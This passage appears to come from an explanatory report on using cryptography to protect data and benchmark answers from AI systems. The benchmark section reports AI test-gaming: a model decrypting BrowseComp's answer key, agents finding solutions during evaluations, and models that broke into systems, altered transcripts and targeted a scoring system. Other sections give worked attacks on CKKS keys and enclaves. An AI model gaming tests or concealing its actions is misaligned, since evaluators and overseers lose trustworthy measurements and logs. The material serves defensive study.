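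This is strong evidence about libsignal, because a reader doesn't have to trust the agents that wrote the 6.5 million lines. But Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the result depends on people trusting some 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* lists what the researchers left out, including group chats, accounts on several devices and some of the protection against quantum computers. They also assumed certain basic cryptographic functions were secure and didn't check their code. A different project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the whole app. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google won't reveal what its proof cost, so nobody outside can tell which other owners could afford one.

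The specifications are the weakest point, as in any Lean proof. DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on them, and one of the researchers, Swarat Chaudhuri, warns in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs. In a recent example from mathematics, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem didn't match the Lean proof released alongside it. Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably a valid solution, but anyone who assumed that it verified the paper would have been wrong.

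Even a complete proof of the app wouldn't stop an agent that has permission to read the phone's screen.

### Agents that need a password

Many agents need a credential to do their work, such as a password for another system. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to write appointment reminders, and the agent has to look up tomorrow's appointments in a password-protected database.

The simplest way to let an AI agent use a password is to put it in the model's context, the text that the model processes to produce its next output. Agents usually resend the whole context at every step, so in a job of 40 steps, the company that runs the model would receive the password 40 times and might keep it in its logs. The model could also copy the password into an answer or a file, either by mistake or by following instructions in a document it read.

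The hospital could instead put the password in the agent's environment, meaning a file or setting on the computer where the agent's programs run. The model writes a script that refers to the password by a name, and the computer fills in the real value when the script runs. This prevents many accidental leaks, but an agent that can run scripts can also print the password. A failed connection may also put the password into an error message, which the model reads.

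A third method uses a broker, a separate program on a machine that the agent can't log in to. Only the broker has the password.

1. The hospital's staff decide in advance which requests to allow. For this job, they allow the agent to read the times and patient numbers of tomorrow's appointments.
2. The agent sends the broker a request without any credential.
3. The broker checks which agent sent the request and whether the staff have approved requests of that kind. If not, it refuses.
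4. The broker uses the password to get a token from the database's login service. The token is a random string that works only for this query and expires in ten minutes.
5. The broker attaches the token to the request, sends it to the database and returns the resulting rows to the agent.
6. The broker records the request. After ten minutes, the database rejects the token.

The model sees neither the password nor the token. The token's short life limits the damage if it leaks elsewhere, for example through the database's logs. If the hospital changes the password every 90 days, a password stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average, while a stolen token works for another five minutes.

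Limiting what a token can do is at least as important as making it expire. At 1,000 records a second, a thief with an unrestricted five-minute token could copy 300,000 records before it expired. If the token could read only tomorrow's 300 appointments, the thief could copy only those 300 records, however fast they worked.

A broker hides the password from the model, but the model still reads every row that comes back. The hospital can reduce this exposure by having the agent write the reminder with blanks for the name and address, which another program fills in when it prints the letters. The broker also can't restrict the agent's requests if the agent can change the list of approved ones, so a coding agent should not maintain the broker that holds its credentials.

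For some apps, the safest choice is to give agents no access. Observer reports that Whittaker wants app developers to be able to block agents.

### People who hold keys

An adversary that can't reach a key may be able to talk someone into using it. It could pose as a colleague who has lost access, or imitate a manager's voice on the phone. In a small 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked the link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now well out of date, steered quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers better than people paid to persuade them.

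The usual safeguard is to require several people to approve any use of an important key. How well this works depends on the approval rule and on how easily each person is fooled. Suppose three of five people must approve a request. If a message has a 10% chance of fooling each person, independently, it has a 0.9% chance of fooling at least three. If the chance for each person is 54%, the chance of fooling at least three rises to 57%, so a single key-holder would be slightly safer.

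The hospital can fix this by letting any one refusal stop the request until the holders have spoken to each other. The adversary then has to persuade the first three people it approaches. If it has a 54% chance of fooling each person, its chance of success falls to 0.54³, or 16%. With a 10% chance of fooling each person, it falls to 0.1%. However, one absent-minded or stubborn holder can delay an urgent request.

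These figures hold only if the holders make their mistakes independently, and a convincing fake order from the director could fool all of them. Each holder should therefore confirm a request through a channel that the requester didn't choose, for example by calling a number from the hospital's own directory. If the request comes from an AI agent, the approvers should see the exact action they are approving, because the agent's own summary might leave out something important.

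Approval also works better if nobody has to hand over the key or combine shares of it on an ordinary computer. A hardware security module can count the approvals and perform the one operation they cover without releasing the key.

### What a model has already read

Encrypting a document protects only the new ciphertext. It doesn't change any readable copy that already exists, including one that a model has read.

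If the document is only in the model's context, the hospital can end the session, and a new session will start without it. But the company may have kept the conversation in its logs, and some agents save notes for later sessions. The hospital has to ask for those copies to be deleted and usually can't check whether they were.

Training is harder to undo. It adjusts the model's billions of weights, and each document changes many of them slightly, so no one can remove a document by erasing one part of the model or destroying a key. The developer could train the model again without the document, which is expensive. It could also filter the model's answers or train the model not to repeat the text, but the information may remain in the weights and come out in reply to a differently worded question. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can't change their copies.

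The owner can't easily find out what a model has retained from its training data, either. A model often doesn't retain a passage that appeared once, and is more likely to retain one that appeared many times. The owner knows a password has leaked if the model outputs it, but a model that hasn't output the password might still do so when given a better prompt.

The practical response depends on whether the secret can be changed. The hospital can change a password, and should do so at once so that the model's copy no longer works. Replacing an encryption key protects only new ciphertexts. A diagnosis can't be changed, so the hospital has to keep it from the model in the first place.

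## Keeping published test answers from models

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. A high score means little if the model has already seen the answers. Many authors would like people, but not models, to read the answers for checking or study. Encryption can't keep the answers from models if anyone may read them, so the author has to name the people who may, like the four graders of the 500-question exam described earlier.

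### How answers get out

Most benchmarks are on the open web, where crawlers collect them as training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination levels ranging from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models did much better on the leaked questions in two of them, but the leaks made little difference in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

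Researchers also leak questions by testing models, since the company that runs a model receives every question. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have given test data to OpenAI's models under terms that didn't rule out training on it. The data totaled 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

Publishing a model's output can also leak the test questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a benchmark with restricted access and never stored the question text. A check before release still found 5,669 matches to that text in 198 files, because the model had repeated the questions while reasoning about them.

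An agent with web access can find an answer during the test, even if its training data didn't include it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran such agents on six sets of medical questions. The searches turned up answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. The researchers report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test. But they counted only three of 149 questions from that test where the main agent found the actual answer, so leaked answers alone can explain an increase of at most 2 percentage points.

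### What each measure stops

| Measure | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Developers who filter their training data for it | Developers who don't, and agents that search the web |
| Crawler rules | Crawlers that obey them | Other crawlers, and anyone who finds a copy on another site |
| Encrypted file with a published key | Crawlers and search engines that only copy text | Any reader that can follow the decryption instructions |
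| Password-gated access | Crawlers and agents without a login | Authorized users who repost the answers, and agents that use their accounts |
| Private test set run by its owner | Anyone who can't reach the owner's computers | The company whose model receives the questions |

Canary strings spread after 2022, when the creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, put one unique string in their files so that developers could filter the files out of training data. It is unclear how well this has worked. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the string. It was therefore almost certainly in their training data, but the test answers may not have been, because blog posts about testing also quote the string.

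Google filters for the text of benchmark questions instead of canary strings. The post's author considers this weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers it stronger because it also catches copies without the string. The commenter would still prefer to do both. Using both makes sense because a text filter can miss a page that discusses the answers without quoting the questions. Neither filter stops an agent from searching the web for answers during a test, and a unique string may help it find the file.

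Crawler rules also depend on cooperation. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should not visit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company's crawler follows these instructions and skips pages that need a password or a sign-in. Other crawlers may ignore the file, but a server that requires a password won't send them the page without it. The password can't protect a copy that an authorized user has posted elsewhere.

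*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, requires users to request access and agree to run any AI model that grades the answers either locally or with a provider that guarantees not to train on them. The testing software keeps the solutions encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory. Researchers who want a place on the leaderboard must also submit their model for testing on questions that the owners never release. The disk encryption prevents accidental leaks, but an agent with full access to the same computer might find the key.

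### What happened with BrowseComp

BrowseComp is OpenAI's test of how well agents find obscure facts on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp's 1,266 questions as hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify. OpenAI encrypted the questions and answers it published, but the password is the canary string in the same file, and the decryption program is also public.

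In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 got 11 answers through leaked material. For two of them, it recognized the test and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic then corrected the scores.

| Setup | Leaked solutions found | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| One agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |

For the group of agents, Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran the 11 questions again, and the model still got eight right. For the single agent, Anthropic marked all three answers wrong. Each correction lowered the score by three questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points. However, the model had decrypted the answers to the whole test when it needed only two.

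The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed, partly because of login requirements and file formats. Anthropic doesn't regard the behavior as a security failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search, but it is concerned about how far a model might go to finish a task. It wants evaluators to treat the integrity of tests as a continuing contest with the models.

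Headlines such as the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, may suggest that the model broke a cipher. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, replies that a file with its key beside it is only obfuscated. It adds that real access controls worked, and that login requirements alone blocked six attempts.

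The critic is right that no cipher was broken, but the case still matters because many authors had relied on their readers being either people or simple crawlers, not agents.

Keeping the password secret would not have been enough either, because the cipher is weak. It hashes the password into 32 bytes and repeats them to encrypt the text, so a 320-character question uses the same bytes ten times, and the answer in the same row uses them again. An adversary could probably exploit this reused pad to recover the text without the password.

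*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that papers, leaderboards and logs also increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers. When a test is public, evaluators can block pages known to contain its answers and read the agents' transcripts. Anthropic did both for Humanity's Last Exam. One model flagged suspicious transcripts, and people checked them to confirm. A better detector later found three cases the first one missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

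### A stronger procedure

An author who expects capable agents can keep the answers private and publish only what outsiders need to check the test.

1. Encrypt the answers with AES-256 under a random key. Keep the key off every computer that a tested model can reach.
2. Publish a salted hash, the commitment described earlier, for each question and its answer. Use a fresh random number each time. For 500 items the list takes 16 kilobytes, and any later change to an item will show.
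3. Let an independent auditor choose items at random and check them.
4. Send the tested model only the questions, and grade its replies on a separate computer. If another model does the grading, it sees the answers, so the author should run it locally.
5. When a group of items has served its purpose, release it together with its random numbers. Anyone can then confirm the hashes and grade the old replies again. Replace those items, because future models may train on them.

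Rajore and colleagues calculate how many items the auditor needs to check. If at least 5% of the items are bad, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is at most 0.95^100, or 0.6%. For a 500-question exam, checking 100 items means showing the auditor a fifth of the questions. If the auditor checks only 59 items, that limit rises to 5%.

The hashes stop a dishonest author from improving the chosen items before the auditor sees them. But the author could still show the auditor one test and give the models another. To rule this out, the author can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the test used the committed items, without revealing them. A secure enclave that runs the test can also check the hashes directly. The later release allows a simpler check if someone other than the author recorded the questions each model received.

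*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, follows part of this procedure. Its owners run every test and publish the results and the method. They plan to release about ten to twenty sample grammar items per language so readers can judge the difficulty. These items were never part of the live test.

### Why a private test can still mislead

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the safeguard each one defeats. Keeping the test private stops its questions from entering the training data. But a model's training may still have included the published case report behind a medical question, or ended after the event the model is supposed to predict. It may also have included so many similar questions that the model can apply a familiar pattern without the reasoning the author wanted to test.

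An agent can also obtain the answer during the test, so evaluators have to check every run. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched their own logs for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that agents succeeded by finding solutions in at least 0.3% of logs for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

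Logs aren't reliable evidence if the agent can change them. Angulo and colleagues report that investigators found altered transcripts after models under test broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they were targeting the scoring system.

### Testing a model whose owner won't share it

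If a model's weights are public, the test's author can download them and run the test alone. With a closed model, either the company that owns it sees the questions or the author sees the weights, unless they use a third party, a secure enclave or multi-party computation.

Rajore and colleagues built a system that supports all these arrangements. They measured its speed on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and calculated the traffic for a test of 5,153 items. The times for the whole test are calculated from their per-item figures.

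| Arrangement | What both sides must trust | Time per item | Whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | The third party, which sees everything | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Enclave | The hardware and its maker | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | The cryptography, and each other to follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

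The enclave adds about 1% to the running time. Multi-party computation takes about 230 times as long, mostly because the two sides exchange nearly 39 gigabytes per item. The researchers connected their computers at 24 gigabits a second. At 1 gigabit a second, sending the data would take 18 days. Each item was about 100 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and the two sides would have to exchange more data for each token.

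Enclaves cost much more to run without a graphics chip. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on ordinary processors. The enclave publishes a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test data and the testing code, so outsiders can confirm which model produced the score. Running the model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip.

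Suppose the 500-question exam needs 1,000 tokens per question. The test would cost $29 and take 75 hours in this enclave, or 60 cents and 41 minutes on the graphics chip. The cost hardly matters for a model this small. Having to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory is a bigger problem. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the graphics chip. That 7.5-point difference is about 30 times the correction to the BrowseComp scores, so a private test of a compressed model can be less accurate than a test of the uncompressed model with slight answer leakage.

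Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary testing, and Rajore and colleagues measured far less. For a model that fits on one such chip, an enclave is the most practical way to protect both sides. But in 2025 the technology didn't support several graphics chips working together, which the largest models need. Both sides also have to trust the hardware maker, since a flaw in the enclave could expose both the questions and the weights. An enclave can't keep a web-search test fully private, because the agent's queries reveal the questions to the search engine.

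### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a published score harder to reproduce. *M-GATE* argues that another team could follow its method to build a comparable test, and that readers can trust its scores because professional annotators validated the grading. A second test can show that the method works but not whether a particular score on the first test was right, so readers still have to trust the first test's owners about the questions, answers and grading.

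Wrong answers also go uncorrected for longer when few people can see them. If 25 of an exam's 500 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%. Readers of a public test would eventually report such errors. An auditor who checks 100 of the answers would find about five errors, enough to show that the test needs work, but about 20 would remain. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that audits can miss problems and that private data is harder for other researchers to obtain.

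The author could publish the questions and hide only the answers, as in the exam. Experts could then report ambiguous wording, but they could also post their own solutions, which encrypting the official answers wouldn't prevent. Outsiders also need transcripts to look for cheating, but transcripts often contain the questions. The project behind *When Self-Consistency Backfires* published its derived data and offers the raw transcripts only to people who accept the benchmark's access terms.

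Releasing items after use restores much of the outside checking that secrecy prevents. Outsiders can find errors and correct the old scores, although by then someone may have chosen a model based on the wrong ones. The test's author also has to keep writing new questions, which is expensive when each one needs an expert. The expense is easiest to justify for tests that companies or governments use to make decisions. For a small research benchmark, it may be better to publish everything with a canary string and accept that the scores will become less reliable as the answers spread.

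## Letting an AI service compute on data it cannot read

A hospital that wants a commercial model to work on its patient records can't withhold them, because the model has to process them. Three tools let a service process such records while hiding them from some of the people and programs involved.

| Tool | Who can't read the records | What has to hold | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Anyone on the service's side | A lattice problem is hard, and the hospital guards its key | Roughly 10,000 times the running time |
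| Multi-party computation | Any single server among those that share the work | The servers' operators don't pool what they hold | Seconds to minutes per pass, and gigabytes of traffic |
| Secure enclave | The machine's operator | Nobody tampers with the hardware | A few percent on a suitable graphics chip |

### Adding numbers without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone calculate with ciphertexts, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the plaintexts. Most schemes build on learning with errors, the problem of solving equations that contain small errors. A toy version with arithmetic modulo 101 can be checked by hand. The hospital's secret key is the pair (3, 7). Messages are whole numbers from 0 to 3, and the hospital multiplies each by 25 so that a small error doesn't turn one message into another.

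1. To encrypt the message 1, the hospital picks two random numbers, 10 and 20. It calculates 10 × 3 + 20 × 7 = 170, which is 69 modulo 101, then adds 25 for the message and an error of 1. The ciphertext is (10, 20; 95).
2. To encrypt the message 2, it picks 40 and 5, which give 40 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 155, or 54. Adding 50 for the message and an error of −2 gives 102, or 1. The ciphertext is (40, 5; 1).
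3. The service adds the two ciphertexts number by number and gets (50, 25; 96).
4. To decrypt the sum, the hospital calculates 50 × 3 + 25 × 7 = 325, or 22, and subtracts it from 96. The result is 74. The nearest multiple of 25 is 75, so the message is 3.

The service has added 1 and 2 without learning either number or their sum.

The errors add up as well. Here 1 and −2 partly cancelled to make −1, but the service can't count on that. Rounding works only while the total error stays below 12.5, half the distance between two messages. If each fresh ciphertext has an error of at most 2, the service can safely add six of them. Adding seven could bring the error to 14, and the hospital would then decrypt the wrong number without noticing. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number multiplies its error too. Three times the first ciphertext is (30, 60; 83), which decrypts to 78, so the error has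 grown from 1 to 3. Most of a language model's work is multiplication by known numbers, because the service knows the weights and only the data is encrypted.

Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. Decrypting the first one means calculating 95 − 10s₁ − 20s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two parts of the key. The service doesn't know s₁ or s₂, but it can multiply this formula by the one for the second ciphertext, 1 − 40s₁ − 5s₂. The result also has terms in s₁², s₁s₂ and s₂², so the ciphertext grows from three numbers to six, and the service needs extra encrypted material from the hospital to shorten it again. Each error is multiplied by the other message, among other things, so errors grow much faster than in addition.

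Until 2009, nobody knew how to keep calculating once the errors had used up the available room. Craig Gentry's solution was bootstrapping, in which the service decrypts the ciphertext without seeing the result, using an encrypted copy of the key supplied by the hospital. For the sum above, the service would put the encrypted key values 3 and 7 into the formula 96 − 50s₁ − 25s₂ and round the result, all under encryption. This would give a new encryption of 3. Rounding removes the old error, as in any decryption, and leaves only the error from the bootstrapping calculation itself. Bootstrapping helps only if that calculation is short enough to leave room for further work, which a modulus of 101 doesn't allow.

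Real schemes use far larger numbers. The modulus in *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is 1,763 bits long, which is enough for 13 multiplications in a row between bootstrapping steps, plus another 15 that bootstrapping itself uses up. A full-size ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes about 29 megabytes, roughly 220 times the space the numbers would need unencrypted.

Bootstrapping also adds an assumption, known as circular security, that an adversary can't exploit an encryption of a key under that same key. There is no known attack on the schemes in use, but nobody has proved that the assumption follows from the hardness of learning with errors. Every deployment that uses bootstrapping relies on it, according to *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026).

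### How long a language model takes

Researchers who run language models on encrypted data mostly use CKKS, a scheme from 2017 that packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. CKKS treats the encryption error like a rounding error and leaves it in the result. This works well for neural networks because they usually tolerate small inaccuracies.

A model also needs division and exponentials, but the service can only add and multiply. Programmers replace these functions with polynomials, which can be long. Kanpak and Unat use one with powers up to 47 for a single function. Long polynomials use up the available multiplications, so the service has to bootstrap often. Yu and colleagues found that such functions took up more than 70% of an earlier CKKS system's text generation time.

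Their solution is to combine CKKS with TFHE, a scheme that usually handles one number at a time but can look up any function in a table while it bootstraps. One step in a language model turns a list of scores into proportions by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For 1,024 scores, this step took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone and 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone. It took 22.2 seconds with CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the single division.

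Generating text adds another difficulty, because a model needs each token before it can compute the next. In most earlier systems, the service sends back encrypted scores for the possible next tokens, and the client decrypts them, picks a token and returns it encrypted. By Kanpak and Unat's measurements, a client would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens this way from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Their own system picks each token under encryption, so the client can disconnect after sending the prompt. Because the service can't tell when the model has finished, the two sides have to fix the length of the answer beforehand.

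Two other groups have tested larger models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed one pass through all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 input tokens, which suits users who can put confidential text at the end of a long public prompt.

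| Source | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, 0.12 billion parameters | One H100 | 4,630 seconds for the prompt, then 544 per token |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 311 to 407 seconds per token (estimate) |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 seconds for one pass over 128 tokens |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds for the prompt, then 33 per token (estimate) |

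The two estimates call for some caution because Yu and colleagues added up the times of separate modules, and Park and colleagues timed one layer and multiplied by 32. None of the four papers timed a whole answer from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kanpak and Unat generated text from start to finish, but with random weights, which don't affect the speed. They project that a token from Llama-3-70B would need 15,668 bootstrapping steps. At their measured speed, those steps would take at least 1.6 hours.

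Even at 33 seconds a token, a 200-token answer would take nearly two hours on eight graphics chips. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 such systems in *SoK* and report that encrypted computation takes about 10,000 times as long as ordinary computation. They consider the method impractical for many interactive applications. Only a fifth of the systems they reviewed run a standard model unchanged with the whole prompt encrypted.

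The times are falling quickly, though. When Fan and colleagues ran an earlier design on the same hardware, it took 1,652 seconds, four and a half times as long as their own. Kanpak and Unat cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544, mainly by storing encrypted intermediate results instead of recalculating them. But two or three more improvements of that size would still leave encrypted models dozens of times slower than ordinary ones.

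Some jobs, such as scoring a record for disease risk, need only one pass. At the $2.50 to $3.50 an hour assumed earlier for a processor, a 366-second pass costs 25 to 36 cents. A hospital could afford that for a few thousand difficult cases, but probably not for a million routine ones. It may not need the service at all, because anyone can download the models in the table, and an ordinary graphics card can run one with 8 billion parameters in plaintext. Homomorphic encryption makes more sense when the company won't release its model.

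Encryption may also change the model's answers slightly. Yu and colleagues report that their method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 1.4% across four models. An older method that used TFHE for all such functions raised it by 116%. In Kanpak and Unat's tests on a very small model, the encrypted version produced a different first token at one of 13 prompt lengths, which can happen when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

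### What the hospital must not send back

The error that CKKS leaves in its results can give away the key. In the toy scheme, a hospital that doesn't round would read the sum as 74 / 25 = 2.96. Suppose it shares this figure with the service, perhaps in a report on accuracy. The service multiplies by 25 to get 74 and now knows that 96 − 50s₁ − 25s₂ = 74, an equation without any error. If the hospital also shares 1.04, its reading of the first message, the service has a second equation:

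50s₁ + 25s₂ = 22 and 10s₁ + 20s₂ = 69 (modulo 101)

Subtracting the first equation from five times the second gives 75s₂ = 20, so s₂ = 7 and s₁ = 3. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack on CKKS in 2021. A real key has tens of thousands of parts, but a single CKKS ciphertext supplies that many equations, so one precise result can be enough. If the hospital had shared only the rounded answers, 3 and 1, the equations would still have contained their errors.

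A hospital that never shares decrypted results with the service is safe from this attack, as Kanpak and Unat note about their own design. If it has to share them, it should first add random noise much larger than the remaining error, which makes the results less precise.

Homomorphic encryption also doesn't stop the service from returning a wrong answer. The service can add 25 to the last number of the first ciphertext, which makes it (10, 20; 19). The hospital then decrypts this to 51 and reads the message as 2 instead of 1, even though the service never knew that the message was 1. The service could also save money by running a smaller model than the one the hospital paid for. Yu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Kanpak and Unat all assume that the service follows the agreed procedure and only tries to learn what it can along the way.

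A service that breaks the rules can learn the key from the hospital's complaints. Suppose it returns the first ciphertext with 1 added to the last number, then 2, then 3, and so on, and the hospital complains whenever the answer is wrong. The decrypted value starts at 26 and rounds to the right message until it passes 37.5, so the first complaint comes when the service has added 12. The service can then work out that the original error was 1. If it also knows the message, it has an equation without an error, and with enough of these it can find the key. The attack works even against schemes that round their results.

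The hospital can check for cheating by mixing in records whose correct scores it already knows. Because all the records are encrypted, the service can't tell which ones are tests. As with the auditor's sample of exam questions, 59 test records would very probably expose a service that mishandles 5% of records at random. After a failed test, the hospital should stop using the key instead of asking the service to try again. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the service ran the right model, but producing one would add to a computation that is already very slow.

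### Dependence on structured lattices

CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, a structured version of learning with errors (LWE), and needs that structure to fit thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. TFHE encrypts single numbers with plain LWE, but its table lookups use structured ciphertexts, some of which encrypt the secret key for the plain LWE encryption. An attack on the structured problem would therefore endanger both schemes.

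This makes Anthropic's November 2026 lattice algorithm more relevant to homomorphic encryption than to web traffic. The algorithm improves relative to older attacks as the structured blocks grow, and CKKS systems use blocks of 65,536 numbers, compared with 256 in ML-KEM. CIRG's reassuring estimate for ML-KEM therefore doesn't automatically apply to CKKS. A hospital whose records must stay secret for 25 years should want a separate estimate before it uploads them, since the service can keep the ciphertexts. Homomorphic schemes based only on plain lattices exist, but they are even slower.

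### Splitting the work among several servers

Multi-party computation doesn't need homomorphic encryption. In a common version, the hospital splits each number into shares that are each random on their own, and gives one share to each server. Suppose servers A and B work modulo 101 on the secret numbers x = 12 and y = 5. For x, A holds 30 and B holds 83, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101. For y, A holds 61 and B holds 45, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101.

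To add x and y, each server adds its share of x to its share of y. A gets 91 and B gets 27, which add up to 118, or 17 modulo 101. To multiply, the servers also need random numbers that someone has prepared in advance.

1. Before the computation, the servers receive shares of two random numbers, a = 40 and b = 77, and of their product, c = 50. A holds 15, 90 and 8, and B holds 25, 88 and 42. Neither server knows a, b or c.
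2. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The servers exchange the results and learn that x − a = 73 and y − b = 29. Since a and b are random, this tells them nothing about x and y.
3. Server A calculates 8 + 73 × 90 + 29 × 15 + 73 × 29 = 9,130, or 40. Server B calculates 42 + 73 × 88 + 29 × 25 = 7,191, or 20.
4. The new shares, 40 and 20, add up to 60, which is 12 × 5. The servers can keep calculating with them or send them to the hospital.

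The method works because xy = (a + 73)(b + 29) = c + 73b + 29a + 73 × 29. The servers can use each set of random numbers only once, like a page of a one-time pad.

Each multiplication takes little arithmetic, but the servers have to exchange messages. They can exchange the messages for independent multiplications together, so the waiting time depends on how many multiplications have to happen in sequence. If a model needed 1,000 exchanges in a row and each took 40 milliseconds between two cities, the servers would spend 40 seconds waiting.

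*PUMA* (2023, published in a journal in 2025) reports that LLaMA-7B takes about five minutes to generate one token with this approach. Rajore and colleagues' system for private testing needed only about 12 seconds per pass, but sent nearly 39 gigabytes each time. Fan and colleagues' homomorphic pass over 128 tokens took about 30 times as long, but the encrypted input for such a pass would fit in 16 ciphertexts of the size given above, less than half a gigabyte in total, plus some large key material that the hospital sends once. Homomorphic encryption could therefore be faster on a slow connection.

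The data stays secret only if the operators don't collude. If A and B combine their shares of x, 30 and 83, they recover its value, 12, and the hospital cannot detect this. Two cloud companies may have commercial reasons not to collude, but a court could order both to hand over their shares, and an AI system that broke into both could combine them. The operators should therefore use different software and staff, for the same reasons as the holders of a shared key.

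The hospital can avoid this problem by running one of the servers itself. The company can't reconstruct a record without the hospital's share, and the hospital can't reconstruct the company's weights. But the hospital then needs a powerful computer and has to stay connected throughout the computation. Like the homomorphic systems, many of the faster protocols assume that every party follows the rules. Others detect a cheating server by attaching a secret tag to every shared number, which takes more computation and traffic.

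### Enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave lets the service compute on plaintext, so the computation loses little speed. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory and blocks other programs on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. Before the hospital sends anything, it needs evidence that a real enclave is at the other end and is running the right software, which remote attestation provides.

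1. The chip's maker gives each processor a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a digest of the software loaded into it.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the random number, the digest and a public encryption key generated inside the enclave.
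5. The hospital checks the signature and compares the digest with that of a program that it or an auditor has examined.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the record so that only the software in the enclave can decrypt it.

Several large companies offer AI services that follow this pattern. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software its servers run, and a phone sends data only to servers that prove they are running a version on a public list. The list makes it hard for Apple to process one person's data with a special version of the software without outsiders noticing. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025, also use attested hardware.

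### Attacks with a circuit board

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves in server processors. In each, the attacker puts a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read protected data on Intel SGX and defeated attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
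| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recovered an attestation key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Recovered attestation keys from Intel processors and secret keys from an AMD enclave |

All three exploit how these processors encrypt memory. To save time and space, the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. The designers knew that such a scheme loses the indistinguishability game, but they were mainly concerned with attackers who could reach the machine only through software.

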